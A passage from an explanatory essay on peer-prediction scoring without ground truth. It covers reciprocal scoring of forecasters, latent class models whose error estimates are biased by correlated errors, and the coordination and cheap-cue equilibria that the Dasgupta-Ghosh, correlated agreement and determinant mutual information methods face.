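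They also offer a mathematical model in which each forecaster cares about both the truth and the prize, and does best to report her own evidence. In the model, nobody knows anything about the answer beforehand, but in practice forecasters usually start from some shared figure. Suppose an official projection puts deaths at 300,000, while one forecaster's own research points to 400,000. She trusts both equally, so she believes 350,000. She expects the others' research to average 350,000 too, but they will also give the projection half the weight, so she expects them to say 325,000. If she cares only about the prize, 325,000 is her best report. If everyone keeps reasoning this way, they all end up at 300,000, the common-knowledge answer, as in Waggoner and Chen's examples. If everyone gives equal weight to the truth and the prize, she reports about 333,000.

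Using the other team as the reference therefore doesn't by itself make honesty optimal, because its members may be excellent forecasters but don't see her evidence.

### A test on questions with answers

In their first study, Karger and colleagues tested whether reciprocal scoring produces accurate forecasts on questions whose answers would later be known. In June 2021 they recruited people through the online platform Prolific to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the number of earthquakes worldwide. After excluding people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers, they had 1,284 participants in three randomly assigned groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes for accuracy, measured by the Brier score. Another competed for five $100 prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of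 17 "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier tournaments. In the control group, a lottery decided who got the prizes.

For each quantity, participants gave a central estimate and four other figures, ranging from one they thought had a 5% chance of being too high to one they thought had a 95% chance. The table shows median errors, where lower is better, on a scale that sets the control group's average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

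| Group | Error of the central estimate | Error of all five figures |
|---|---|---|
| Control | -0.34 | -0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | -0.52 | -0.51 |
| Brier scoring | -0.53 | -0.61 |
| Superforecasters | -0.87 | -0.82 |

On the central estimate, the main measure, reciprocal scoring and Brier scoring were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. With averages instead of medians, reciprocal scoring produced only two thirds of Brier scoring's improvement (0.12 against 0.18), so the study doesn't rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

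Brier scoring did better across all five figures (p = 0.03), but its forecasts may not have been better. The measure adds up the squared distances between each figure and the outcome, so a forecaster minimizes it, on average, by giving the same number five times, however uncertain she is. By the groups' median answers, the Brier group gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two.

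A bigger limitation is that the superforecasters were themselves competing for accuracy prizes, so participants were predicting people who were trying to predict the truth. With an unanswerable question, the organizer can't pay the reference panel for accuracy, so both sides are guessing at each other. The study didn't test that case. The instructions may also have encouraged accuracy. They told participants that the superforecasters would be scored on matching one another, but added that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible.

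### Thirteen COVID policies

The second study did have both teams predict each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with strong records and asked them how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They then asked how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or either of two policy bundles. The difference between the two answers estimates how many lives a policy would save. The tournament lasted two weeks, and forecasters worked alone for the first four days before they could see their teammates' forecasts and arguments. The prize depended on how close each person came to the other team's median.

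The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The two teams combined expected the most from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020. They expected almost no benefit that year from a $20 billion prize for a vaccine.

Nobody can check these figures, but the forecasts without any new policy can be checked. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of exceeding 300,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. Two forecasts are weak evidence of anyone's skill, especially in a pandemic, and a team can misjudge the total and still rank the policies correctly. But the errors show that two strong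 teams can agree closely on policies while both are far too optimistic about the pandemic.

Karger and colleagues also compared the ranking with later studies of real policies. The forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last, and a study of 114 areas in Europe also found restrictions on large gatherings to be among the least effective measures. But the forecasters rated the stay-at-home order the best single policy, while several studies found only weak evidence for it. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. Because the real policies differed from the ones in the questions, these comparisons can't show much about whether the ranking was right.

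In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes deviated from them, by 15% on average. Seven of the 19 had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information the other team lacked.

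### Information the other team may not have

Karger and colleagues anticipated this last problem. Suppose a forecaster finds a useful article in a language that few people read. If she thinks the other team hasn't seen it, she does best to ignore it. They propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she should assume that they know about it.

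With teams of twelve, as in their own study, the same calculation gives 28%. Suppose the article would raise a careful forecaster's estimate from 250,000 deaths to 350,000. With the larger team, she would do best to report 349,500, practically her true belief. With a team of twelve, she would do best to report 322,000, even if anyone who finds the article convinces all his teammates immediately.

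The calculation also assumes that people search independently, but forecasters who use the same search engines and read the same sources don't. Suppose the article is equally likely to be effectively impossible to find or moderately easy, with a 20% chance for each person. Each person's overall chance is still 10%, but a team of 50 now misses the article half the time, and doubling the size of the team makes almost no difference. She does best to report 300,000, which discards half of what she learned. Large teams help much less with information that only an unusual specialist would find than with information that is merely scarce, and organizers often recruit experts to find the specialist kind.

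### Whether agreement predicts accuracy

Reciprocal scoring is meant for questions without answers, so its value depends on whether people who predict their expert peers well also predict the world well. The first study provides only indirect evidence on this, because it compares the accuracy of groups that worked under different incentives. The groups could be equally accurate even if, within the reciprocal group, the people closest to the panel were no more accurate than the rest. The tournament data of Witkowski and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Agreement with the crowd identified the better forecaster about 73% of the time, but the questions were short-term and the forecasters expected the outcomes to decide their scores.

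Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call scores based on other people's judgements a "silver standard". They propose to trust such scores only where they reduce noise, reduce bias or predict measurable outcomes. They warn that two teams that converge on the same answer may share a misconception, and that this risk is greatest for hypothetical policies, where no outcome will ever show that the teams were wrong.

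Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose a test in which forecasters answer two versions of every long-range question. Forecasters would predict, say, the state of the world in 2024, and also what the other team will predict about it. The organizer can score the second answer within days and the first once the outcome is known, then measure how well the early scores predict the later ones at longer and longer ranges. The researchers hypothesize that forecasts made under reciprocal scoring will lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon lengthens, because people take more care when they get feedback soon. They say that nobody yet knows how quickly the link between the two kinds of score will weaken.

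## How shared errors bias the scores

Agents who share a misconception agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain, and scoring them against each other rewards that extra agreement. As a result, an agent who is often wrong can outscore one who is never wrong.

### Losing to an agent who makes the same mistakes

Let a be the chance that the agent is wrong about a yes/no question, e the chance that her reference is wrong, and b the chance that both are. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability (a - b) + (e - b), so they agree with probability

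A = 1 - a - e + 2b.

If their errors are independent, b = ae. If the errors have correlation ρ, then

b = ae + ρ√(a(1 - a)e(1 - e)).

Suppose the agent and the reference are each right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 9% of questions and agree on 58%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are both wrong on 19.5% and agree on 79%. An agent who is always right would agree with this reference on only 70% of questions, so she would score nine points lower than the less accurate agent with correlated errors.

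When an agent corrects one of her mistakes, she gains a match if the reference was right about that question and loses one if it was wrong. She therefore scores higher than a perfect agent whenever the reference shares more than half of her mistakes (b > a/2). In the example the reference shares 65% of them, but a correlation of 0.29 between their errors would have been enough.

### Correcting for the error rate

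A designer who knows the reference's error rate can apply the correction for a peer's errors. For plain labels worth one point when right, and a reference that is equally likely to be wrong about either answer, the corrected score is

(A - e) / (1 - 2e).

If errors are independent, this equals the agent's accuracy. The table also shows the result when the designer has to infer e from the correlated pair's agreement. He sees them agree on 79% of questions, assumes they are equally accurate and err independently, and solves (1 - e)² + e² = 0.79. This gives an error rate of 12% instead of 30%.

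| Agent | True accuracy | Agreement | Corrected with the true error rate | Corrected with the inferred rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently of the reference | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Errors correlate at 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.225 | 0.88 |
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

With the true error rate, the correction widens the gap between the correlated agent and the perfect one from 9 points to 22.5. It also gives the correlated agent an accuracy of 122.5%, which is impossible, so the designer can see that something is wrong. With the inferred rate, every score looks plausible, but the perfect agent still scores lower than the correlated one. Any error rate below 0.5 would give the same order, because the corrected score always rises with A.

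### Estimating the wrong variable

Workers who judge websites by their names rely on the same cue. Suppose the name suggests the right category for 70% of sites of each kind, and each worker independently reads the name correctly 95% of the time. A worker's label is right if the name is right and she reads it correctly, or if the name is misleading and she misreads it. The chance of this is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%.

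The three-worker method infers a hidden yes/no variable that makes the labels independent once it is fixed. Here that variable is what the name suggests rather than the truth, because the labels remain dependent when only the truth is fixed.

If 30% of sites are porn, the names suggest porn for 42% of all sites. One worker says "porn" for 42.8% of sites, two workers both say it for 38.05%, and three all say it for 36.02%. The same steps as before then give two numbers that add up to 1 and multiply to 0.0475, which are 0.95 and 0.05.

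| | Estimated from the labels | True |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sites that are porn | 42% | 30% |
| e+ | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| e- | 0.05 | 0.32 |

The company knows that most sites are fit for a general audience, but that is true in both columns. More sites would only bring the estimates closer to 5%. Any single hidden variable that makes the labels independent satisfies the equations, so the company cannot tell from the labels whether the variable it has found is the true label or something else.

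An error rate estimated in this way is either too low or correct, provided that the labels depend on the truth only through the hidden variable and the estimated e+ and e- add up to no more than 1. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, credits this result to Uebersax. In the example, workers mislabel 5% of porn sites with accurate names and 95% of those with misleading names. The true e+ is a weighted average of these two figures, so it can't be below 5%.

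### What agents gain by reporting the cue

With an estimated error rate of 5%, the correction removes the effect of misread names and scores every worker against the name itself.

| Worker | Right about the site | Agrees with a peer | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the content perfectly | 100% | 68% | 0.70 |
| Reads names as her peers do | 68% | 90.5% | 0.95 |
| Reads names perfectly | 70% | 95% | 1.00 |

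A worker who opens a site and finds that its name is misleading has a 5% chance of matching a peer if she reports what she saw, and a 95% chance if she goes along with the name. If the company asks for probabilities, she scores best by reporting the probability that the name suggests porn. The proof that honest reporting maximizes her expected score still holds, but it now applies to predictions about what the name suggests rather than what the site contains.

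*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, so someone who knows the answer is Maine may say Florida too.

They also describe readers who grade essays. Half of the essays are of good quality, and in 80% of all the essays the writing and the quality are either both good or both bad. A reader judges quality correctly 70% of the time. Judging the writing takes less effort, and a reader does it correctly 90% of the time. Two readers agree on 58% of essays if both report quality and on 82% if both report writing.

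A single reader's judgement of an essay's writing matches the essay's true quality 74% of the time, which is more often than her judgement of the quality itself does. Even a reader paid according to the truth would go by the writing if she had to choose one of the two. The harm appears when the designer combines many readers. The majority of 11 readers who report quality is right about 92% of the time, while the majority of 11 who report writing is right only 80% of the time. Adding more readers who report writing wouldn't help, since they would all be wrong about the same well-written bad essays.

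Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking each reader for her own grade and, optionally, for the grades that less careful readers would give. They assume that someone who has read an essay properly can predict the grade it would get from someone who only checked the grammar. The designer can then pay more for information that the superficial grades don't contain. He has to know which judgements are superficial, or collect enough grades on many essays to find out.

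### Tests whose true errors are known

Doctors often have no *gold standard*, a test accurate enough to treat as the truth. Researchers then use *latent class models* to estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests from how often the tests agree. The three-worker method is a simple model of this kind. Pepe and Janes worked out the formulas for three tests in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) and concluded that the estimates "clearly have no basis" if the tests aren't independent given the patient's condition.

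Spencer compares error rates estimated from the agreement among three tests for hearing impairment with error rates measured against a gold-standard test. The data cover 666 people who took all four tests.

| Hearing test | True e+ | Estimated e+ | True e- | Estimated e- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Second | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

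All six estimated error rates are too low, most of them by half or more. The estimated share of people with impaired hearing was 54%, but the true share was 42%. A designer who used the first test as a reference would expect the correction to double the variance of the scores, but with the true error rates it would multiply the variance by about 14.

Spencer's second example is about people rather than instruments. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three survey questions about bad grades, then looked up their real grades in the registrar's records. The table shows how many of those who had received a D or an F did not admit it.

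| Question | True share who didn't admit it | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Did you ever receive a D or an F? | 26% | 2% |
| Did you ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 59% | 45% |
| What was your worst grade? | 25% | 1% |

Graduates who concealed or forgot a bad grade when answering one question evidently tended to do the same on the others. The published averages imply that about 60% had received a D or an F, but the model estimated about 45%. Its hidden variable was closer to whether a graduate admits to a bad grade than to whether they had one. False claims of a bad grade were rare, and the model estimated their frequency well.

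The overly optimistic estimates in Liu and Chen's tests fit the same pattern. For example, the estimates for dermatologists judging skin lesions would make sense if some harmless lesions look malignant to everyone.

### Two tests in two populations

A designer with only two peers per question can't use the three-worker method, but he may be able to use a model that Hui and Walter published in 1980. Two tests give four possible combinations of results, whose frequencies add up to 1, so one population supplies three independent numbers. There are five unknowns, namely two error rates for each test and the share p of people with the disease. A second population supplies three more numbers and adds only one unknown, its own value of p. That makes six equations in six unknowns. For example, both tests are positive with probability

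p(1 - e₁+)(1 - e₂+) + (1 - p)e₁- e₂-.

According to *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, the model assumes that the disease is more common in one population than in the other, that each test has the same error rates in both, and that the tests' results are independent given disease status.

The model has six equations and six unknowns, which leaves no extra data to test these assumptions. Suppose the company has one batch of sites with 30% porn and another with 60%, and two workers who judge sites by their names. The names suggest porn for 42% of the first batch and 54% of the second. The model estimates a 5% error rate for each worker, as the three-worker method did.

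Spencer discusses Gastwirth and Sinclair's application of the model to 411 burglary and car theft trials from the 1950s in which both the jury and the judge had given a verdict. They treated the two crimes as the two populations. The model estimated that judges convicted none of the innocent and would have acquitted 1% of the guilty, and that juries convicted 1% of the innocent and acquitted 19% of the guilty.

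Even if the model is right, its estimate that judges never convict the innocent has a standard error of 40 percentage points, so the estimate is almost uninformative. Spencer also doubts that error rates are the same in every case, since some cases have much stronger evidence than others. In addition, the judge and the jury hear the same witnesses. If a witness lies convincingly, both may convict an innocent person, and the model will treat their agreement as evidence of guilt. The estimates may therefore measure how well judges and juries assess the evidence presented, rather than how often they are right about the defendant.

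### When only some of the peers share errors

When all the peers rely on the same cue, their shared errors count as agreement, so they all look more accurate than they are. When only some peers share errors, the others can look worse than they are.

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated studies of 500 people, half of them infected. Four antibody tests tended to miss the same infected people. A fifth test, a bacterial culture, made its errors independently and gave false positives for only 1% of uninfected people. When the culture's false positive rate was estimated with a model that assumed all five tests were independent, the 95% interval contained the true rate in only 8.3% of 1,000 simulated studies. With a model that allowed for the shared errors, the interval contained the true rate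 in 96.9% of them.

The independent model overestimates the culture's false positives because it can't account for all the cases where the four antibody tests fail together. Four independent tests that each miss 35% of infected people would all miss the same infected person only 1.5% of the time. When all four miss the same person more often than that, the model treats many of these people as uninfected and counts any positive culture among them as a false positive. It would also overestimate the false positives of an expert who spots what everyone else overlooks.

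Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, measured the bias under a wider range of conditions. They simulated studies of four tests, two of which shared errors among people with the disease. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of 504 combinations of test accuracy, correlation strength, number of people and disease prevalence. A model that assumed independence overestimated the share of cases that the two correlated tests detected, by a median of 9 percentage points and sometimes by as much as 40. It also tended to overestimate how often the other two tests gave false positives.

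### Adding a fourth peer

Under the assumptions of Liu and colleagues, a fourth worker can't improve the estimates, because the first three frequencies already determine how often four workers all say "porn". But the company can use that prediction as a check. If c₂ and c₃ are the frequencies for two and three workers, the prediction for four is

c₄ = (sum × c₃) - (product × c₂),

where the sum and product are those of 1 - e+ and e-. In the earlier example with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, this is 0.9 × 0.1543 - 0.08 × 0.199, or 12.3%, which is also the true frequency.

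The check can show that some questions are harder than others. Suppose 30% of sites are porn, half of all sites are hard, and workers mislabel 5% of easy sites and 45% of hard ones. The first three frequencies predict that four workers will all say "porn" for 14.1% of sites, but the actual figure is 15.0%. On 300 sites with four workers each, the gap would be about three times its standard error.

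The check can't reveal that everyone relied on the names. In that example, the prediction and the true frequency are both 34.2%, because the labels are independent once the name is fixed. A failed check shows that the model is wrong, but a company that passes may still be measuring how well its workers read names.

When data fail the check, the usual way to find which peers share errors is to compare the observed correlation between each pair of tests with the correlation the model predicts. Okkaoglu and colleagues found that this method flagged the correlated pair in only 12% of their simulated studies and flagged the two unrelated tests in 65%.

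In one simulated example, four tests are each 90% accurate, but two of them make correlated errors. The correlated pair agrees 87% of the time, and every other pair agrees 82% of the time. To fit the higher agreement, the model overestimates the accuracy of the correlated tests and underestimates that of the other two. It then predicts 86% agreement for the correlated pair but only 79% for the two independent tests. Because the independent tests agree more often than predicted, they seem to be correlated. When the correlation was stronger, the correlated pair was flagged less often and the independent pair more often.

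The method worked much better when the independent tests were also much more accurate than the correlated ones. With two independent tests at 90% accuracy and two correlated tests at 60%, it flagged the right pair every time, and its estimated error rates were correct on average. However, a designer rarely knows whether the most accurate peers are also independent.

Detecting that something is wrong is easier. Depending on the statistic, Okkaoglu and colleagues detected a poor overall fit in 65% to 74% of all studies, but in only 42% to 59% of studies of 500 people.

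Keddie and colleagues show that a test's accuracy can remain uncertain even when the data clearly contradict independent errors. They reanalysed results from 320 patients in Thailand who had taken a culture test and four antibody tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. All five tests were positive for 69 patients, but a model with independent errors predicted only 49. Models in which the antibody tests shared errors fitted better, but produced different estimates of how many infections the culture detected. The estimate was 60% if the antibody tests shared errors only among infected patients, 74% if only among uninfected patients, and 67% if among both. The last model made only slightly better predictions than the other two.

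### Peers with different sources

A designer can choose peers who are unlikely to share errors, instead of looking for shared errors afterwards. For example, the designer might show some workers only the names of the sites and others only the pictures, then score each worker against someone from the other group.

Suppose every worker is right 70% of the time, and errors correlate at 0.5 within each group but are independent between groups. Two workers from the same group then agree on 79% of sites, and two from different groups agree on 58%. If all errors were independent, every pair would satisfy 2A - 1 = (1 - 2a)(1 - 2e), where A is the pair's agreement rate and a and e are the two workers' error rates. Given 79% agreement within each group, workers from different groups would also agree on 79% of sites. The lower figure of 58% shows that workers in the same group share errors. If the designer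 assumes that the groups are equally accurate, he can calculate the correct error rate, 30%, from the 58%. If the groups may differ in accuracy, he needs a third group, because agreement between two groups gives one equation with two unknowns.

Scoring predictions against a peer's works only if the groups' errors are independent given the true label. Pepe and Janes argue that researchers must justify any assumption about dependence partly from biological knowledge of how the tests work. For example, two tests that measure the same substance in the blood are likely to be wrong about the same patients. Similarly, the designer of a forecasting tournament would need to know what the forecasters read, because those who rely on the same sources may make the same errors.

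Different sources also don't help when some questions are hard for everyone. Keddie and colleagues point out that severe infections are often easier to detect than mild ones, so even tests with nothing else in common may miss the same patients. In the earlier example, two agents are each wrong on 5% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones. Their errors have a correlation of 0.21 even if they never use the same information. Even with the true error rate, the correction would put each agent's accuracy at 91%, when it is actually 75%.

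### Verifying a sample

The surest way to check for shared errors is to find the true answers to a random sample of questions and count how often the agent and the reference are both wrong. If that happens on 19.5% of questions, the designer needs a sample of about 241 (1.96² × 0.195 × 0.805 / 0.05²) to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. In the example where the two agree on 79% of questions, the designer only has to look up about 190 of the answers, because when the two disagree on a yes/no question, they can't both be wrong.

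A much smaller sample is enough to detect a problem. A designer who infers from 79% agreement that each worker is wrong 12% of the time expects both to be wrong on 1.4% of sites. Among 40 sites, he would expect fewer than one such case but would find about eight.

Once he knows the rate b, he can calculate the agent's error rate as 1 - A - e + 2b. But this doubles any error in b, so if b is off by 5 points, the agent's error rate will be off by 10. If the agent labelled the same 240 sites, he could score her directly against the true answers and get her accuracy to within about 6 points.

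Measuring b once and using it for many agents would take less work, but agents share the reference's errors to different extents. If the designer applied the 19.5% from the correlated pair to the agent who is always right, he would conclude that she is right 61% of the time.

At 7.5 cents a label, the company's intern could check all 240 sites for $18. For the mask mandate, the organizer would have to use similar questions that do have answers and assume that forecasters share errors about as often on those questions as on the mandate.

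## Coordination on answers that carry no information

Agents can agree without sharing a misconception if they all settle on one answer and ignore the questions. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's 2005 method rewards them more for this than for honesty. In the earlier example, where half of all products are good and each customer's impression is right 80% of the time, honest customers receive 0.782 on average. Two customers who always say "good" match every time and receive 0.898 each, and neither would gain by changing only her own answer.

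Kong and colleagues worked out every equilibrium of the method when there are two possible signals. They found between seven and nine, and this example has nine.

| What every customer does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always says "good", or always says "bad" | 0.898 |
| Reports honestly, or always reports the opposite | 0.782 |
| Gives a fixed report after one impression and randomizes after the other (four versions) | 0.765 |
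| Flips a coin | 0.718 |

One remedy is for the designer to choose a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than any other equilibrium except the two in which everyone always gives the same answer. The designer then fines each agent if all the *other* agents gave the same report. An agent's own report doesn't affect whether she pays the fine, so her best report stays the same, but if everyone gives the same answer, everyone is fined.

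The fine works only if there are enough agents that honest ones rarely all give the same answer. If the share of satisfied customers could be anything from 50% to 90%, 30 agents are enough. One signal must also be more common than the other. Otherwise, customers who swap the labels earn as much as honest ones, as they do here.

### An experiment with Halloween sweets

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reported the first controlled experiment on this problem. The experiment tested Jurca and Faltings's version of the method, which can compare each report with several others and includes the 2005 method as a special case.

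Players on Mechanical Turk read a story about children who visit a house on Halloween. The house is one of two equally likely types. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both give out gummy bears otherwise. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown asks the children what they got and pays them according to their claims.

Players saw the payment table and had to pass a quiz before they started. They then played 20 or 30 rounds with the same two or three partners. They couldn't talk, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims. Each player earned $1 plus her average payment per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. In total, 1,988 people played 861 games.

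| Version | Payment to each if all make the same claim | Expected payment if all are honest | Games that settled on a fixed pattern of claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's pays most | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | $0.91 | 46% on M&M's | about 5% |
| Three players, both claims pay the same | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
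| Four players, unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.80 | $0.90 | under 5%, with one player dissenting | none |
| Four players, unanimity pays badly | $0.15 | $0.50 | under 2% on M&M's | none |

In the first version, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% at the start to 46% at the end. In the second, the payments gave players no reason to prefer either sweet, but gummy bears were slightly more common (55%). Some players wrote afterwards that they had deliberately used this difference in frequency to coordinate.

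The last two versions removed the reward for unanimity, but only 16% to 20% of players reported truthfully throughout. In the third version, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random, perhaps because they didn't understand the payment table.

In a fifth version, 411 of the 1,988 people played alone for a fixed $0.90 a round, and two thirds of them were honest in every round. Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude that peer-based payments may do harm where honesty takes no more effort than strategic answers. However, this version differed from the others in more than the payments, because its players also had no partners to watch.

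Lehmann points out that the task favoured fixed pay, because it took players no effort to repeat what they had received. Kong and colleagues add that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium, whereas someone running a real survey would ask for honest answers. The instructions stressed that players could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check. Players also had the same partners for many rounds, which made coordination easier than it would be for reviewers who meet a new stranger on each question.

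Other evidence is mixed. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a study by Faltings and others in which uninformative answers didn't seem to be a problem. But it notes that the study's questions had many possible answers, which makes it harder for participants to converge on one.

### Subtracting agreement on different questions

Workers who always say "general audience" agree as often about different sites as they do about the same site. Dasgupta and Ghosh used this fact in 2013 to design a method for yes/no questions that scores each worker against a peer so that constant answers gain nothing.

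1. Choose a site that both have labelled. She gains a point if their labels match.
2. Choose a second site that she has labelled and a third that her peer has labelled. She loses a point if those two labels match.

The workers don't know which sites the designer will use for which step. A worker's expected score is the rate at which the two workers' answers match on the same site, minus the rate at which their answers match on different sites. Suppose 30% of sites are porn and honest workers have error rates of 0.2 and 0.1.

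| What both workers do | Agreement on the same site | Agreement on different sites | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "general audience" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Label honestly | 77.8% | 57.2% | 0.21 |

Constant answers are still an equilibrium. If a worker's peers all say "general audience", she earns zero whatever she answers, so she has no reason to change. But the workers would now all be better off if everyone answered honestly.

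Shnayder and colleagues call the method *strongly truthful*, meaning that honesty has a higher expected payment than any other strategy except swapping the labels, which pays the same. Two workers and three sites are enough, and the designer doesn't need to know how common porn is. The proof assumes that the sites are alike before anyone looks at them, that what a worker sees on one site is independent of the others, and that her signals are positively correlated with her peer's.

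### More than two possible answers

With more than two possible answers, subtracting chance agreement can reward people for hiding what they know. Suppose students grade each other's essays as low, medium or high. For each pair of grades, the table shows how often two honest students give that pair to the same essay, minus how often they would give it to two unrelated essays.

| | Peer says low | Peer says medium | Peer says high |
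|---|---|---|---|
| Student says low | 0.18 | -0.08 | -0.10 |
| Student says medium | -0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Student says high | -0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For example, both students say "low" for 34% of essays. Each says it for 40% of essays, so they would both say it for 16% of unrelated pairs. The difference is 0.18.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's method counts only exact matches, so honest students earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.26. If both students call every medium essay "high", they agree on 88% of essays and 52% of unrelated pairs, so they earn more, 0.88 − 0.52 = 0.36.

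Shnayder and colleagues propose a remedy called *correlated agreement*, which treats any two grades with a positive entry in the table as a match. A medium and a high now count as agreement, and honest students earn 0.18 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.36. Merging the two grades also earns 0.36, so students gain nothing by it. The remedy guarantees *informed truthfulness*, which means that no strategy earns more than honesty and that answers that ignore the essay earn strictly less. This guarantee is weaker than the one for two answers because some dishonest strategies can earn as much as honesty.

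The original guarantee extends to several answers if seeing one grade makes each of the other grades less likely for a peer. Shnayder and colleagues found that grades on a large online course platform don't meet this condition. Correlated agreement requires the designer to know which pairs of grades are positively correlated, but not how strongly. The designer can estimate this from the reports if there are many questions, but the guarantee then holds only approximately.

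Yuqing Kong's *determinant mutual information* does without this knowledge. According to Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, the designer divides the questions that two agents have both answered into two sets. For each set, he makes a table of how often each pair of answers occurs and calculates its determinant, which for yes/no questions is

Pr[both say 1] × Pr[both say 0] - Pr[first says 1, second says 0] × Pr[first says 0, second says 1].

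He then pays both agents the product of the two determinants. When an agent applies the same strategy to every question, she multiplies the determinant of each expected table by the same number. That number is 1 if she is honest, 1 or -1 if she relabels the answers, and strictly between -1 and 1 for any other strategy, including 0 if she always gives the same answer. A negative sign cancels in the product. So she can't expect to earn more than she would by being honest, and if the honest determinants aren't zero, only relabelling earns as much.

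Each set must contain at least as many questions as there are possible answers, or its determinant is always zero. With yes/no questions, the method therefore needs at least four questions, two in each set. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the method performed badly because its scores were very noisy.

All three methods reward whatever two agents' answers have in common, including mistakes. In the earlier pairs, each agent is right 70% of the time. If both answers are equally common, Dasgupta and Ghosh's method gives the pair with independent errors a score of 0.58 - 0.50 = 0.08, and the pair whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 a score of 0.79 - 0.50 = 0.29. An agent who is always right would score only 0.20 when paired with any of these agents. Determinant mutual information favors the correlated pair even more, giving it about 13 times the independent pair's score.

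### Impressions that don't fit the form

These guarantees also assume that an agent's observation is one of the answers on the form. But a student who reads an essay forms a more detailed impression than "high" or "low". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that most of the equilibria that exist with only two possible impressions disappear when the impression is a number.

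In their main example, an impression is the sum of the essay's quality and the reader's own error, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the teacher defines "high" as an impression above 0.1 and pays readers for agreeing. A reader whose impression is 0.11 knows that it is partly error, so she expects her peer's impression to average only 0.055. She gives him a 48% chance of saying "high", so she is better off saying "low".

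If readers like her switch to "low", the effective threshold rises, and readers just above the new threshold face the same choice. Eventually everyone says "low". If the teacher had set the threshold below zero, everyone would end up saying "high". A threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any small deviation from it leads to one of these outcomes. The answers can become useless without anyone colluding or even noticing the pattern.

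Dasgupta and Ghosh's method stops this drift because a reader gains by saying "high" whenever her impression makes a "high" from her peer more likely than usual. But in the same example, every threshold moves towards zero. A teacher who wants only the best tenth of essays marked "high" will eventually find half of them marked "high". Frongillo and colleagues find similar limits for determinant mutual information. They suggest using correlated agreement to collect three or more grades and letting the teacher convert them to "high" or "low" afterwards, which gives her more choice over the cutoff.

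### Cheap cues

Agents may also have several kinds of evidence about the same question. A student who glances at an essay can see its length and formatting without reading the argument. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that when agents have such evidence, no method can guarantee that honesty is the most profitable equilibrium. They assume that the designer pays according to reports alone and doesn't know the distribution of the signals.

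The proof starts with any two kinds of evidence that the method can get agents to report, where reporting the first pays at least as well as reporting the second. In one possible setting, the first kind is an essay's length and the second is its quality. The designer sees only reports, so he can't tell which kind he is paying for, and agents earn at least as much by reporting length as by reporting quality.

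If judging quality takes effort and seeing the length takes none, everyone is better off reporting length even when both kinds of evidence have the same distribution, because they save the effort. So for every such method there is a setting in which all the agents prefer the wrong equilibrium.

In the earlier website example, workers who judged sites by name were right 68% of the time, compared with 87% for those who judged the content. Yet under Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, workers who read only the names earn 0.39 each, while those who look at the content earn 0.21. Reading only the names also saves the time it takes to open the sites.

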